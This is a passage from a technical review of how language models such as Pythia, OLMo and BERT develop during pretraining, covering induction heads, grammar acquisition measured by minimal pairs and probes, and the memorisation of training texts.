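| Pythia-1B | Xu | First strong head by 2.1B; at least three by 6.3B |
| OLMo 1B | Xu | First head by 2B or 10B; three by 23B |
| OLMoE | Xu | By 20B, its first public checkpoint |
| Two-layer GPT-2 | Aoyama and Wilcox | Around 0.064B |

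The last row shows that induction heads don't always form at a few billion tokens. Aoyama and Wilcox trained small GPT-2 models with several batch sizes and found that the timing depends on the number of weight updates as well as the number of tokens. Pythia was trained with very large batches, so it got few updates per billion tokens.

Context length may also affect when induction heads form. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) proved that, for a minimal task and a modified transformer, the time until an induction head forms grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the context would quadruple that time. This setting is far from ordinary pretraining. Forming an induction head earlier does not necessarily make the final model better, since *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*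 (2025) reports a non-monotonic relation between the time of emergence and the final validation loss.

Attention sinks, which are heads that put most of their attention on the first token whatever it is, form on a different schedule from induction heads. In Pythia-1B, the share of heads that were sinks rose gradually, from 11% at 6 billion tokens to 58% at 300 billion. In OLMo 1B it was 7% at 117 billion tokens and 70% at 264 billion. Xu calls the OLMo jump a sharp phase transition, but those two checkpoints are 147 billion tokens apart, about half of an entire Pythia run, which is too wide a gap to show whether the rise was sharp. Induction heads clearly formed before attention sinks in both OLMo 1B and OLMoE.

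### The algorithm stays while the heads change

Biderman and colleagues complain in their *Position* paper that most circuit studies examine one model, often at one checkpoint. This would be a serious problem if circuits kept changing after they formed, and Tigges and colleagues found that some parts of them do.

In Pythia-160M, head 6 of layer 4 became a name-mover after 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion. The main successor head lost that role near the end of training, just as a head in the last layer took it over. Task performance hardly changed during these shifts.

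To find out whether the method changed along with the heads, they worked out how the trained models complete sentences such as "When Ann and Tom went to the shop, Ann gave a drink to". The right answer is "Tom". The circuit has three steps:

1. Induction heads, joined in most sizes by duplicate-token heads that attend to earlier copies of the current token, supply the information that "Ann" has already appeared.
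2. S-inhibition heads use this to steer the next heads away from "Ann".
3. Name-mover heads copy "Tom" to the output, and copy-suppression heads lower the probability of "Ann".

At each checkpoint, Tigges and colleagues disrupted one step of the circuit at a time, along its specific path to the next, and measured how much performance causally depended on it. The scores were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step. In models from 160M to 2.8B parameters, they stayed stable from the circuit's formation to the end of training. The test sentences are easy, and the researchers think the results might well differ for harder tasks, which allow more than one solution.

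Xu finds the same turnover among induction heads. In all three models, only about a third of the heads that pass the test either when induction first appears or at the end of training pass it at both points. The two strongest early induction heads in OLMoE had ratios of 165 and 156, which fell to 3 and 1. In OLMo, the two groups differ only because more heads began to pass later.

Knocking out groups of heads showed that former induction heads no longer contributed to induction if they had become attention sinks. They still contributed if they had become duplicate-token heads, presumably because finding the earlier occurrence of a token is half of induction. A score based on attention patterns can therefore miss heads that the circuit depends on.

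### How much in-context learning do induction heads explain?

"In-context learning" has two common meanings. Olsson and colleagues' score measures how much loss falls as a text goes on. Many other researchers mean few-shot learning, where a model picks up a task such as translation from a few examples in the prompt. Olsson and colleagues chose the first meaning because it is more general, and accept that it doesn't isolate any particular ability.

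Function-vector heads are a second candidate mechanism for few-shot learning. A function-vector head's output represents the task to perform, such as "give the French word", while an induction head's output represents a token to copy. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared the two kinds in seven Pythia models, from 70M to 6.9B parameters, and two GPT-2 models. It found that they are distinct mechanisms with important correlations between them. This weakens arguments for induction heads based on timing, and even some based on knock-outs, because removing the heads with the highest induction scores may also remove part of the function-vector mechanism.

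The link between induction heads and in-context learning is clearest in artificial settings, because in ordinary text many other uses of context also improve prediction. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), a small transformer that had to choose between two labels given in its context stayed near 50% accuracy, then jumped to 99.99% as induction heads formed. Cutting the direct connection from the first layer's heads to the output lowered accuracy by only 0.01 points, so the induction heads in the second layer were producing the correct answers.

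In the OLMo 2 checkpoints, abilities appear over a much longer period on a more demanding task. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) tests the 1B and 7B models on prompts that contain either two labels used twice each or four labels used once each. Both models could copy a repeated label at the first checkpoint examined, after 21 billion tokens for the 1B model and 42 billion for the 7B.

Knocking out sixteen duplicate-token heads removed this ability. In the 1B model at 21 billion tokens, the repeated label's margin fell from +0.11 to −1.96. The 1B model did not learn to withhold a label when none was repeated until somewhere between 315 and 839 billion tokens. The ability to retrieve a label by its class came last. The 7B model could do this by 630 billion tokens, with 67% accuracy, and the 1B model never learned to.

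These checkpoints start too late to show when induction heads form. Pythia-1.4B might have shown this, but it performed at chance on this task throughout. The OLMo 2 results do show that, at least on this task, a good deal of in-context learning can develop hundreds of billions of tokens after simple copying.

### Heads that help tell word senses apart

Attention also helps a model work out which meaning of a word a sentence uses. For example, "lamb" is food in "marinated lamb" and an animal in "friendly lamb". Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, studied when Pythia models learn such distinctions. They measured how far apart a model's internal representations of an ambiguous noun were in 504 pairs of sentences that share the noun. They then checked how well these distances explained people's ratings of how related the two meanings were.

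Performance shifted markedly at steps 1,000 and 2,000 (2.1 and 4.2 billion tokens). Pythia-14M was close to its final score by then, though its distances explained only 15% of the variance in the ratings. Larger models kept improving, and the 6.9B model reached 60%, not far below the 64% agreement among people.

Rivière and Trott then looked for heads whose attention from "lamb" to "marinated" rose along with performance. In Pythia-14M, two heads in layer 3 stood out. They disabled these heads at every checkpoint and compared the damage with that from disabling two control heads in the same layer. Disabling the original two began to do clearly more damage at about step 1,000. Averaged over training, it left the model with 21 percentage points less of its normal score than disabling the control heads did. One of the original two mattered more early in training and the other mattered more later,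 a pattern they call "passing the baton".

The experiment shows that the heads contribute to telling word senses apart, but not that this is their function. When Rivière and Trott put "sort of" between the adjective and the noun, one of the two heads attended to "of". Its function seems closer to attending to the previous word. Pythia-410M had heads that were robust to such changes, but disabling six of them lowered the explained variance by only about 0.001 on average and made no difference in the best layer. Trott attributes this to redundancy among the larger model's many heads. The main developmental pattern recurs across random seeds of Pythia-14M, but the heads that specialise differ from seed to seed.

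### Do these heads make models less like human readers?

Pythia's fit to human reading times peaks early in training, at about 2 billion tokens. Michaelov and Levy attribute this peak to n-gram-like predictions. Aoyama and Wilcox noticed that specialised heads form at the same point. Pythia alone isn't enough to determine whether 2 billion tokens matters in itself, so they trained GPT-2 models with no, one or two attention layers and with different batch sizes, which changes when specialised heads appear.

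They measured fit by how much a model's surprisals improve a statistical prediction of reading times that already uses other features of the text. They also tracked induction heads and heads whose attention follows grammatical links, such as the link between a verb and its subject. In three of the four sets of reading data, fit peaked at about the same time as the transition, even though the transition came up to 1,000 times later in some models than in others, counted in training tokens. The exception was MECO, which has some known data errors.

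That rules out 2 billion tokens as a fixed limit, but the evidence is still correlational. Aoyama and Wilcox therefore tried two interventions.

**Removing heads after training.** They disabled each head in turn, in five models at five checkpoints each, to test whether removing a specialised head improved the fit to reading data. In Pythia-70M at 2 billion tokens, on one set of reading data, disabling heads with higher prefix-matching scores tended to improve the fit more, with a correlation of 0.7. In the GPT-2 models the correlation tended to be negative, and no correlation remained significant after correction for the number of tests. They conclude that individual heads don't explain the decline.

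**Preventing heads from forming.** They trained two-layer GPT-2 models with a penalty on the attention patterns they wanted to suppress:

training loss = prediction loss + λ · Σ α

One version penalises the sum of attention weights between grammatically linked words, and the other penalises the sum of the attention that produces copying. The penalised models had almost none of the heads their penalty targeted. Models with the grammatical penalty generally ended up fitting human reading better. On one corpus, their fit levelled off or kept improving, depending on the strength of the penalty, while the ordinary model's fit declined. Penalising copying had mixed effects and made the fit worse on MECO.

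This is the strongest causal evidence here, though the decline persisted in many of the models, and a penalty during training changes much more than a few heads. It also suggests that induction heads aren't the main cause, because the one-layer models declined too, and they can't form induction heads. The model without attention layers showed no such decline. It predicts each token from the current one alone, so it can't get past bigrams. Both results fit Michaelov and Levy's account. The grammatical heads may matter because they help a model use more than the last word or two.

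## When do models learn grammar?

Attention heads that follow grammatical links form in Pythia at about 2 billion tokens, but that alone doesn't show when a model starts to use verbs correctly. Researchers test this by checking which of two sentences the model gives a higher probability, or by looking for grammatical information in its activations, the numbers each layer computes for each token.

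### Behaviour on minimal pairs

A minimal pair consists of two sentences that differ as little as possible, only one of which is acceptable:

- The sisters of the pilot are asleep.
- The sisters of the pilot is asleep.

The researcher adds up the log probabilities of the tokens in each sentence of a pair. The model is right if the acceptable sentence gets the higher total, and guessing scores 50%. The test works on any checkpoint, including early ones that can't yet answer questions. Warstadt and colleagues published the standard collection of English pairs in *BLiMP* (2019). It has 67 tasks of 1,000 pairs each, in 12 groups.

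In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) found that Pythia-1B's accuracy on subject–verb agreement tasks rose from near 50% at 128 million tokens to above 90% at 4 billion. A smaller bend in the accuracy curve at 1 billion tokens may mean that the model could handle irregular plurals such as "women" before it could handle sentences with a distracting clause between subject and verb. In the smaller PolyPythias models, van der Wal and colleagues found that accuracy on gender agreement, such as matching "herself" to a woman's name, started to rise between steps 100 and 1,000 (0.2 to 2.1 billion tokens). During the same steps, these models suddenly developed a strong preference for male words.

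Models need more text to learn some parts of grammar than others. *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?* (2020) compares models trained on corpora of different sizes. Nearly all the improvement on agreement came between 1 and 10 million words. Improvement was slower, spread between 1 and 100 million words, on filler-gap dependencies (linking "what" to the missing object in "what did she buy") and island effects (limits on where such links are possible). These are separate finished models, so the figures don't translate directly into checkpoints of one run.

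The average over all 67 tasks also hides some unusual learning curves. *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models* (2026) plots accuracy on each task for a 124M GPT-2 model trained on 10 billion tokens. On a few tasks, the model ended well below 50%, meaning it consistently preferred the wrong sentence. On one test of reflexive pronouns, accuracy rose early and then gradually fell.

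*A Systematic Assessment of Language Models with Linguistic Minimal Pairs in Chinese* (2024) has the most detailed curves, from 705 checkpoints of Pythia-style models in five sizes with three seeds each. For most phenomena, accuracy barely changed in the first 100 million tokens, then rose steeply and began to level off at around 1 billion. On several phenomena, it dipped just after 100 million tokens, then recovered. The paper's tentative explanation is that models first learn which words go together within a phrase, and that these local patterns sometimes favour the wrong sentence.

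BLiMP covers only a limited part of English syntax, according to *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a systematic review. Its scores also depend on more than grammar. *Subword models struggle with word learning, but surprisal hides it* (2025) found that progress on BLiMP is strongly entangled with progress on learning words in models that read text as word fragments, as Pythia does.

### Probing the activations

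To test whether a checkpoint holds information about parts of speech, researchers run it on text in which linguists have labelled every word as a noun, a verb and so on. They then train a probe to predict the labels from the activations, without changing the model. They usually report F1. For nouns, this combines the share of predicted nouns that are nouns with the share of actual nouns that the probe finds. Macro-F1 is the average F1 across all the classes.

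A probe's high F1 doesn't necessarily show that a model has learned grammar. *Subspace Chronicles* (Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues, 2023) reports that probes on BERT models with random weights scored more than 60% on parts of speech. Even an untrained network turns each word into a fairly distinctive pattern of numbers, so a probe can memorise which patterns belong to nouns.

Description-length probes, which Voita and Titov introduced in 2020, charge for this memorising. Imagine sending the labels to someone who already has the activations. You can send the probe, plus whatever extra bits are needed to fix its uncertain or wrong predictions. The total codelength is

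L = −E_θ∼β [Σ log₂ p_θ(y | x)] + KL(β‖γ)

The first term is the codelength of the labels y given the activations x and a probe θ. The second is the codelength of the probe, where β is the distribution over probes after training and γ is a prior that favours very simple ones. A probe that has to memorise thousands of words needs a long code. If the model marks all nouns in a similar way, a simple probe is enough. Researchers divide L by its value for the untrained model to get a codelength ratio, where lower is better.

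A linear probe also identifies the directions in activation space that encode the information. The angle between these directions at successive checkpoints, called the subspace angle, measures how much the representation has changed, from 0° for no change to 90° for a complete change.

Müller-Eberstein and colleagues applied all three measures to five MultiBERTs runs and nine tasks, from parts of speech to question answering. Many scores were already close to their final values at the earliest public checkpoint, step 20,000, so the team retrained the start of each run and saved 29 more checkpoints.

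F1 scores rose steeply between steps 1,000 and 10,000. By step 10,000, scores for parts of speech and text topics were above 90% of their final values, while scores for syntactic dependencies (which word depends on which) kept improving slowly until about step 100,000. Scores for closed classes such as pronouns and determiners settled early. Those for nouns and the names of people and organisations kept improving, presumably because there are always more of these words to learn. Scores for sentiment and inference between sentences had a second, smaller rise after step 100,000.

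It is hard to say how much text this took. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues put step 10,000 at 133 million tokens, but 10,000 batches of 256 full sequences, at 512 tokens each, would contain 1.3 billion. Both figures can be right only if most sequences were much shorter than 512 tokens.

Van der Wal and colleagues repeated the analysis on PolyPythias with seven of the nine tasks, dropping question answering and inference. F1 and the codelength ratio began to improve around step 1,000 (2.1 billion tokens), and scores on most tasks had levelled off by step 10,000 (21 billion). The curves were similar across model sizes, as were the final ratios for syntactic tasks. On tasks that depend more on meaning, such as sentiment and named entities, models above 100M parameters ended up 5 to 10 percentage points better.

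Gender agreement in these models started to improve before the probes' F1 rose much. This may be because a probe can already guess from word identity, so its F1 starts high and the first grammar the model learns raises it only a little.

### What keeps changing after accuracy levels off

In the BERT models, the codelength for parts of speech kept shrinking after F1 had stopped rising. The subspaces moved by about 45° between checkpoints during the steep phase and by 5° to 20° at the end. This pattern doesn't simply follow the learning rate. The Pythia subspaces were also still moving at the end of training, by around 20°.

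Bayazit and colleagues tried to find out what these later changes consist of. They used a crosscoder, which extends an older tool, the sparse autoencoder. An autoencoder rewrites a model's activations as a long list of features, nearly all of them zero for any given token, and then rebuilds the activations from the list. Ideally each feature stands for something recognisable, such as "plural noun". Autoencoders trained separately on two checkpoints produce two lists that nobody can match up. A crosscoder learns one list f for several checkpoints c at once:

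f = ReLU(Σ_c W_enc,c · x_c + b_enc)

x̂_c = W_dec,c · f + b_dec,c

ReLU sets negative values to zero. Each checkpoint has its own weights W for writing its activations x_c into the list of features and rebuilding them as x̂_c. Training minimises the reconstruction error, with a penalty that keeps most features at zero. Here the list had 16,384 features, and the activations came from the middle layer.

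The researchers chose checkpoints by looking for jumps in agreement accuracy and changes in the similarity of activations between checkpoints. For Pythia-1B, this gave the checkpoints at 128M, 1B and 4B tokens and the final one. For OLMo 1B, the turning points were 2B, 4B and 33B tokens, after which accuracy mostly levelled off while the activations kept changing up to 3T. In the multilingual BLOOM-1B, accuracy jumped at 6B tokens, by amounts that varied by language, and levelled off by 55B.

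They then estimated how much each feature contributes to choosing the right verb at each checkpoint, by approximating the effect of setting the feature to zero. They divided each estimate by the feature's total across checkpoints to get each checkpoint's share of the effect. In Pythia-1B, a feature that responds to "-ans" in words such as "vans" had shares of 0.53, 0.33 and 0.15 at 1B, 4B and the end of training. A feature that detects plural nouns for people had shares of 0.02, 0.68 and 0.30. A feature for prepositions had 99% of its effect at the end, although accuracy had been flat since 4B.

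So the model seems to replace detectors for particular word endings with more general grammatical ones, without getting better at the task. BLOOM shows something similar across languages. Its most important features for number agreement overlapped more across English, French, Spanish and Portuguese at 341B tokens than at 55B, though its accuracy was about the same. The overlap was smaller for Hindi and Arabic.

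The evidence has three weaknesses. The researchers labelled the features by hand from examples, the features of early checkpoints are hard to interpret, and the gradient method only approximates the effect of removing a feature.

*When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* measures late changes differently, by adding random noise to the activations until a trained probe fails:

σ* = the smallest σ at which accuracy(h + ε) < 0.6, with ε ∼ N(0, σ²)

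The main test uses pairs such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman" in the early OLMo 2 1B checkpoints. The probe's accuracy was 94% at step 4,000 (8.4 billion tokens) and 95% at step 36,000 (76 billion). Over the same period the critical noise, σ*, was essentially flat after correction for the scale of the activations, going from 13.8 to 15.0. Without the correction it fell from 18.3 to 4.7, but this doesn't show that the representation was becoming brittle, because a given amount of noise does more damage when the activations are smaller.

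Most of the apparent late change was therefore a change of scale. Across five checkpoints of the 7B Olmo 3, σ* rose from 2.9 to 6.2, but those values were not corrected for scale. In a more controlled test, the measure still found a difference after the correction. Copies of one checkpoint, each trained briefly on one of three corpora, had nearly the same accuracy, but the copy trained on repetitive moral statements tolerated less noise. None of these experiments tested grammar, so they are not evidence for the crosscoder results.

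### Form before meaning

Several of these results suggest that models learn grammatical form before meaning. It is hard to test both fairly, because "meaning" can refer to many different things.

*Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compares 32 hand-written pairs of word forms, such as "I love books." and "I love book.", in Pythia, GPT-2, OLMo 2 and Olmo 3. The full stop is needed because "I love book" could continue as "I love book clubs". In Pythia, the probability of the correct forms began to rise before 100 million training tokens and levelled off between 1 and 10 billion. In Olmo 3 7B, it levelled off between 10 and 100 billion, but the public checkpoints start too late to show when the rise began.

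Pythia's scores probably start to rise before the models learn grammar. At 100 million tokens, the models' predictions are still moving towards plain word frequencies, and Pythia-1B is near chance on BLiMP agreement. The models never got some of the sentence pairs right. For example, every Pythia model preferred "This book is my" to "This book is mine".

One measure of when a model learns word meanings is how similar each word's embedding is to its embedding in the final model. In Pythia, this similarity began to climb well after 1 billion tokens and levelled off after 100 billion, compared with about 2 trillion in Olmo 3. But this measures when the embeddings stop changing, not when the model learns what a word means, and the similarity must reach 1 by the end of any run, however long. Both plateaus come about a third of the way through pretraining, so the measure may reflect the length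 of training more than semantics.

*Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax* (Scivetti, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) offers a much better comparison because it tests both the form and the meaning of the same phrases: "let alone", "much less", "not to mention" and "never mind". The form tests check, for instance, whether a model has learned that "let alone" needs a negative. "I could lift a tiny rock, let alone a huge one" is wrong, but the same sentence with "and" in place of "let alone" is fine.

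The meaning test gives the model "I couldn't lift a tiny rock, let alone a huge one" and compares two continuations: lifting the tiny rock is easier than lifting the huge one, or harder. A model could get this right from knowing about rocks, so the test measures how much "let alone" changes its preference compared with "or":

Δ(context) = surprisal(implausible continuation) − surprisal(plausible continuation)

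The model is right if Δ is larger with "let alone" than with "or". In reversed sentences, the speaker can't lift a huge rock, let alone a tiny one. These are a check that the phrase can also push a model towards an implausible conclusion.

Across 19 checkpoints of Pythia-12B, accuracy on form peaked much earlier than accuracy on meaning. Accuracy on BLiMP levelled off well before accuracy on meaning rose above chance, and the same was true for the reversed sentences. Gains in accuracy on meaning from one checkpoint to the next correlated moderately (0.48) with gains in knowledge of physical relations, but hardly at all with gains on BLiMP.

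"Let alone" occurs about 2,900 times per billion tokens in Pythia's training text, and every occurrence is an example of both its form and its meaning, so rarity alone can't explain the gap between the form and meaning results. But Scivetti and colleagues note that the form tests also draw on general knowledge of clauses and conjunctions, which may make them easier.

*Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) reports a similar pattern in the activations of Pythia-6.9B. It measures how much of the activations' size comes from components associated with sentence structure and how much from components associated with meaning. The structure share jumped at step 512 (1.1 billion tokens) and peaked much earlier than the meaning share, which grew gradually in the middle layers.

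One result seems to contradict all this, but its late date for syntax likely reflects the test more than the model. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* reports that in the early OLMo 2 1B checkpoints, probes passed 70% accuracy on morally loaded words at step 1,000, on sentiment at 2,000, on moral meaning that depends on several words at 5,000, and on syntax only at 6,000 (12.6 billion tokens). The paper also gives the likely reason syntax came last. A classifier that sees only which words occur scores 86% on the moral pairs but 59% on the syntax pairs, which often differ only in word order ("handed the finished report" against "handed finished the report"). The probes also average the activations over the whole sentence, which discards much of the information about order.

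### How well the timings agree

The table shows the results on a common scale. "By" means the rise could have started earlier, because the checkpoints were too sparse to show when it began.

| Models | Test | Rise begins | Levels off | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, MultiBERTs recipe | Probes | 13M tokens (up to 130M) | 133M (up to 1.3B) for the easiest tasks | Müller-Eberstein and colleagues |
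| Chinese Pythia-style models | Minimal pairs | 0.1B | About 1B | *A Systematic Assessment of Language Models with Linguistic Minimal Pairs in Chinese* |
| Pythia-1B | BLiMP agreement | After 0.13B | 4B | Bayazit and colleagues |
| Pythia, 14M to 410M | Probes | 2.1B | About 21B for most tasks | van der Wal and colleagues |
| OLMo 1B | BLiMP agreement | By 2B | Mostly by 33B | Bayazit and colleagues |
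| BLOOM-1B | Agreement in several languages | By 6B | By 55B | Bayazit and colleagues |
| Olmo 3 7B | Word forms | Not visible | 10B to 100B | Shirin Abkenar and colleagues |

Models usually learn agreement and other common patterns early, then longer-range syntax, and meaning last. The token counts at which they learn these differ between studies by a factor of a hundred or more, partly because the tests differ and partly because BLOOM's training text is split among many languages.

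Batch size may explain another part. The probing scores of BERT and Pythia both rise between steps 1,000 and 10,000, although a Pythia step covers at least 16 times as much text. As with induction heads, the number of weight updates may matter as well as the number of tokens. But BERT and Pythia differ in too many other ways to confirm this by comparing them.

The suites also differ when progress is measured as a share of the run. *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey, reports that models trained to fill in masked words learn syntactic rules within roughly the first 20% of pretraining. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues put the rapid phase for syntax at 0.5% of pretraining. Performance on grammatical agreement levels off after about 1% of the run in Pythia-1B and OLMo 1B, and after 16% in BLOOM-1B.

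## When do models memorise particular texts?

Grammar is a pattern that millions of sentences share, so no single text matters much for learning it. But a model can also learn one passage well enough to repeat it word for word. The Pythia studies test for this with the first 64 tokens of each training sequence. Researchers give the model the first 32 tokens and let it continue with the most probable token each time. They then compare its continuation G with the original text S:

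score = (1/32) · Σᵢ 1[G₃₂₊ᵢ = S₃₂₊ᵢ], for i = 1 to 32

The bracket is 1 for a matching token and 0 otherwise. A sequence counts as memorised only if the score is 1, so a passage from a software licence doesn't count if the model gets 24 tokens right and the last eight wrong, which scores 0.75.

The test uses 64 of the 2,048 tokens to save compute. *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues, 2023) estimates that running a model on a text takes about a third of the compute of training on it. Testing seven checkpoints on the full corpus would therefore take more compute than the original training run.

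To test whether a text's position in the training order affects how well a model memorises it, researchers need to know that order. Pythia's public data loader reproduces every batch in its original order. Because the order was shuffled at random, early and late texts are alike on average. If the finished model remembers late texts better, their position must be the reason.

### The first test of data order

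Biderman and colleagues expected exactly this when they introduced Pythia. They thought of a transformer as adding new information to its internal representations and gradually working it in, so a recent text should still stand out. To test the idea, they counted the memorised sequences in each batch of 512 for the 12B model. If the rate of memorisation is the same throughout the run, the counts should follow a Poisson distribution, where λ is the average number per batch:

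P(n) = λⁿ · e^(−λ) / n!

The counts fitted this distribution very well, with and without deduplication of the training data. Biderman and colleagues concluded that the order of training texts has little effect on memorisation, so developers can't keep a model from memorising a sensitive text by moving it to a different point in training. They still suggested putting such texts first, so that developers could detect memorisation in a partly trained model.

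A good Poisson fit is weak evidence against a trend, because the distribution of counts doesn't depend on the order of the batches. If λ rose steadily from 9.5 to 10.5 over the run, the variance of the counts would be 10.08 instead of 10, a difference too small to see on a plot. But the average count would be 9.75 in the first half of the run and 10.25 in the second. With about 143,000 batches in each half, that gap is roughly 40 standard errors.

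### A causal design

Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, estimated how much training on a text improves a model's prediction of that text. Nobody can observe how well the same model would have predicted the text without training on it, so they used difference-in-differences, a method from economics that compares changes over time in two groups.

Here is an example with invented numbers. One group of texts enters training between steps 9,000 and 10,000, and the model never trains on a second group. The table gives the average log-likelihood of a text in each group, which is closer to zero when the model predicts the text better.

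| Texts | Step 9,000 | Step 10,000 | Step 95,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on after step 9,000 | −4,800 | −4,740 | −4,300 |
| Held out | −4,700 | −4,660 | −4,205 |

By step 10,000, the model's score has improved by 60 on the trained texts and by 40 on the held-out texts. The held-out improvement estimates how much the model would have improved on the trained texts without training on them, so the estimated effect of that training is 60 − 40 = 20. By step 95,000, the improvements are 500 and 495, and the estimated effect has fallen to 5. Comparing only the two groups' scores at step 10,000 would suggest that training on the texts had made the model worse at them, because the trained texts were harder to begin with.

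In general, for texts trained on in period g and measured at checkpoint c, the estimate is

τ(g, c) = [Y_c(g) − Y_(g−1)(g)] − [Y_c(∞) − Y_(g−1)(∞)]

Y is the average log-likelihood, g − 1 is the last checkpoint before the model trained on the texts, and ∞ marks the held-out group. The method assumes that Y would have improved equally for both groups if the model had trained on neither, and that training on a text doesn't affect Y before it happens. Near-copies of a text earlier in the corpus would break the second assumption, which is one reason to use the Pythia models trained on deduplicated data.

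Lesci and colleagues sampled 100 texts from every 1,000 steps of the first pass through that corpus, up to step 95,000 (199 billion tokens). They measured these texts and 2,000 held-out ones at each checkpoint. The effect of training on newly seen texts was largest early in the run and shrank along with the learning rate, which may be part of why models acquire less new knowledge late in training.

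Most of the early effect faded, levelling off on average about 25,000 steps (52 billion tokens) after the model trained on a group of texts. By step 95,000, the effect was no longer statistically significant for many groups, and it was strongest for the most recent ones. Larger models memorised more and for longer, while the 70M model showed no lasting memorisation of any group.

Lesci and colleagues suggest that large updates early in training make the model memorise new text strongly but also forget older text, and that the small updates near the end do less of both. This remains a hypothesis, because they didn't vary the learning rate. They advise putting texts that the model shouldn't memorise in the early batches.

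They suspect that the Pythia test missed the effect because of its measure and its statistics. In the invented example, a gain of 20 over 2,048 tokens is about 0.01 per token, which raises the probability of each token by roughly 1%. That will seldom change which token is the most probable, so a test that requires 32 exact matches in a row will seldom detect the gain.

### A third test, on Pythia and OLMo

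In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) wanted to let developers prove that someone else's model derives from theirs. If models better remember texts seen late in training, a derived model should carry a trace of the order of the original model's training data that an independent model wouldn't.

Their statistic is a rank correlation between the position t of each text x in the run and how well the suspect model predicts it, compared with an independent reference model:

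φ = ρ( log[p_model(x) / p_reference(x)], t )

The reference model removes most of the variation caused by some texts being easier than others. A random shuffle makes the test exact, because the correlation should be zero for any model independent of the run.

The study used up to a million 64-token texts from each of five training sets, two for Pythia and three for OLMo. In all five, texts from later in the run had a higher likelihood. The correlations were mostly between 0.001 and 0.1, which is clearly detectable over so many texts but of almost no use for predicting the likelihood of a single text. A Pythia-6.9B model trained on the same material in a different order showed nearly no correlation with the original order.

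The trace of training order also lasts. After its first pass through the data, the 7B OLMo trained on another 544 billion tokens, and the order of the first pass was still detectable (p < 10⁻¹⁰). For OLMo-1.7 7B, it was detectable after another 2.3 trillion tokens, though the statistical evidence was weaker. Ai2 had also trained OLMo 2 models three times on the last 50 billion tokens of pretraining, each time in a different order. From 640 tokens of text generated by one of these 7B versions, the test could usually identify that version's training order, though with only two versions for comparison the results varied a lot.

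The same study found that the model published as pythia-2.8b-deduped seems to have been trained on the ordinary Pile instead of the deduplicated one (p = 10⁻⁶⁰). If so, studies that use the documented order to work out when each text appeared in training, such as Lesci and colleagues', have the wrong times for this model size.

In their *Position* paper, Biderman and colleagues accept that the later studies confirmed the original hypothesis. They add that in Amber, too, memorisation was highest for text from the end of the run, and the model gradually forgot earlier data unless it appeared again. The hypothesis holds for what the finished model has memorised, but Lesci and colleagues found that training on a text has a stronger immediate effect on memorisation early in the run.

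### Repetition, templates and forgetting

Most of the text that Pythia can repeat exactly is text that occurs many times in its corpus. Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, sorted the memorised sequences of the deduplicated models into three kinds:

- **Recitation** covers sequences with at least six copies in the corpus, such as licences, scripture and web page boilerplate. Deduplication removed near-identical documents, but it left passages that recur in otherwise different documents.
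- **Reconstruction** covers sequences that follow a simple pattern, such as a repeated phrase or a numbered list. A model can complete "23: 0xf1, 24: 0xf2" without having trained on it.
- **Recollection** covers everything else, much of it legal and religious text that differs slightly from other versions.

Recitation accounts for most memorised sequences in every model. Recollection grows fastest with size, from 4.5% of memorised sequences in the 70M model to 11.3% in the 12B model. The small models are nearly as good at reconstruction as the large ones.

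In the checkpoints of the 12B model, the number of memorised sequences rises throughout training, but more slowly than the number of training texts. Recitation's share falls and recollection's share rises until about 86% of the run (258 billion tokens), when reconstruction suddenly increases. Prashanth and colleagues guess that the model had learned more complex templates by then, but they didn't investigate this.

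This gives another likely reason why the Pythia test found no effect of order. Most of the passages the test counted occur dozens of times in the corpus, so the position of one copy is a poor guide to when the model last trained on the passage.

The Pythia studies rely on whatever repetition occurs in the Pile, whereas *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) controlled how often texts were repeated. It trained pairs of same-sized models, with 1B or 8B parameters, on 100 or 500 billion tokens of web text. For one model in each pair, it added book passages, biographies and test questions to the training data, and randomly assigned each text to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. The texts with zero copies show how well a model can predict such material without training on it. The additions made up 0.08% of the smaller corpus and didn't harm the models' general abilities.

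Memorisation depended on how often a text occurred relative to the size of the corpus. Models memorised a text less strongly when the same number of copies appeared in a corpus of 500 billion tokens rather than 100 billion. They may have forgotten more between copies, since 16 evenly spaced copies would be about 6 billion tokens apart in the smaller corpus and 31 billion in the larger.

Six more 1B models received the added texts during different phases of pretraining. They could forget texts that appeared only early in training. Because the researchers controlled the timing, this is the most direct support for putting sensitive texts early, but the advice applies only to texts that don't recur later in the corpus.

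### Forecasting what a large model will memorise

Before paying for a full training run, a developer would like to know whether the model will memorise a sensitive text. Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues tried to predict which sequences Pythia-12B would memorise, using either smaller, fully trained models or earlier checkpoints of the 12B model itself. Precision is the share of the sequences memorised by the predictor that the finished 12B model also memorised. Recall is the share of the finished model's memorised sequences that the predictor had also memorised.

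Pythia-70M predicts which sequences the 12B model memorises with a precision of 0.956 and a recall of 0.197. If the 12B model memorises 1,000 sequences, the 70M model correctly flags 197, misses 803 and wrongly flags about nine others. The misses matter most because they leave the developer with an expensive model that can leak the text.

The table sets the two kinds of predictor side by side. The compute shares are calculated from model size times token count.

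| Predictor | Tokens | Share of the 12B run's compute | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished 70M model | 300B | 0.6% | 0.956 | 0.197 |
| Finished 1.4B model | 300B | 12% | 0.926 | 0.554 |
| 12B checkpoint | 47B | 16% | 0.918 | 0.500 |
| Finished 2.8B model | 300B | 23% | 0.909 | 0.658 |
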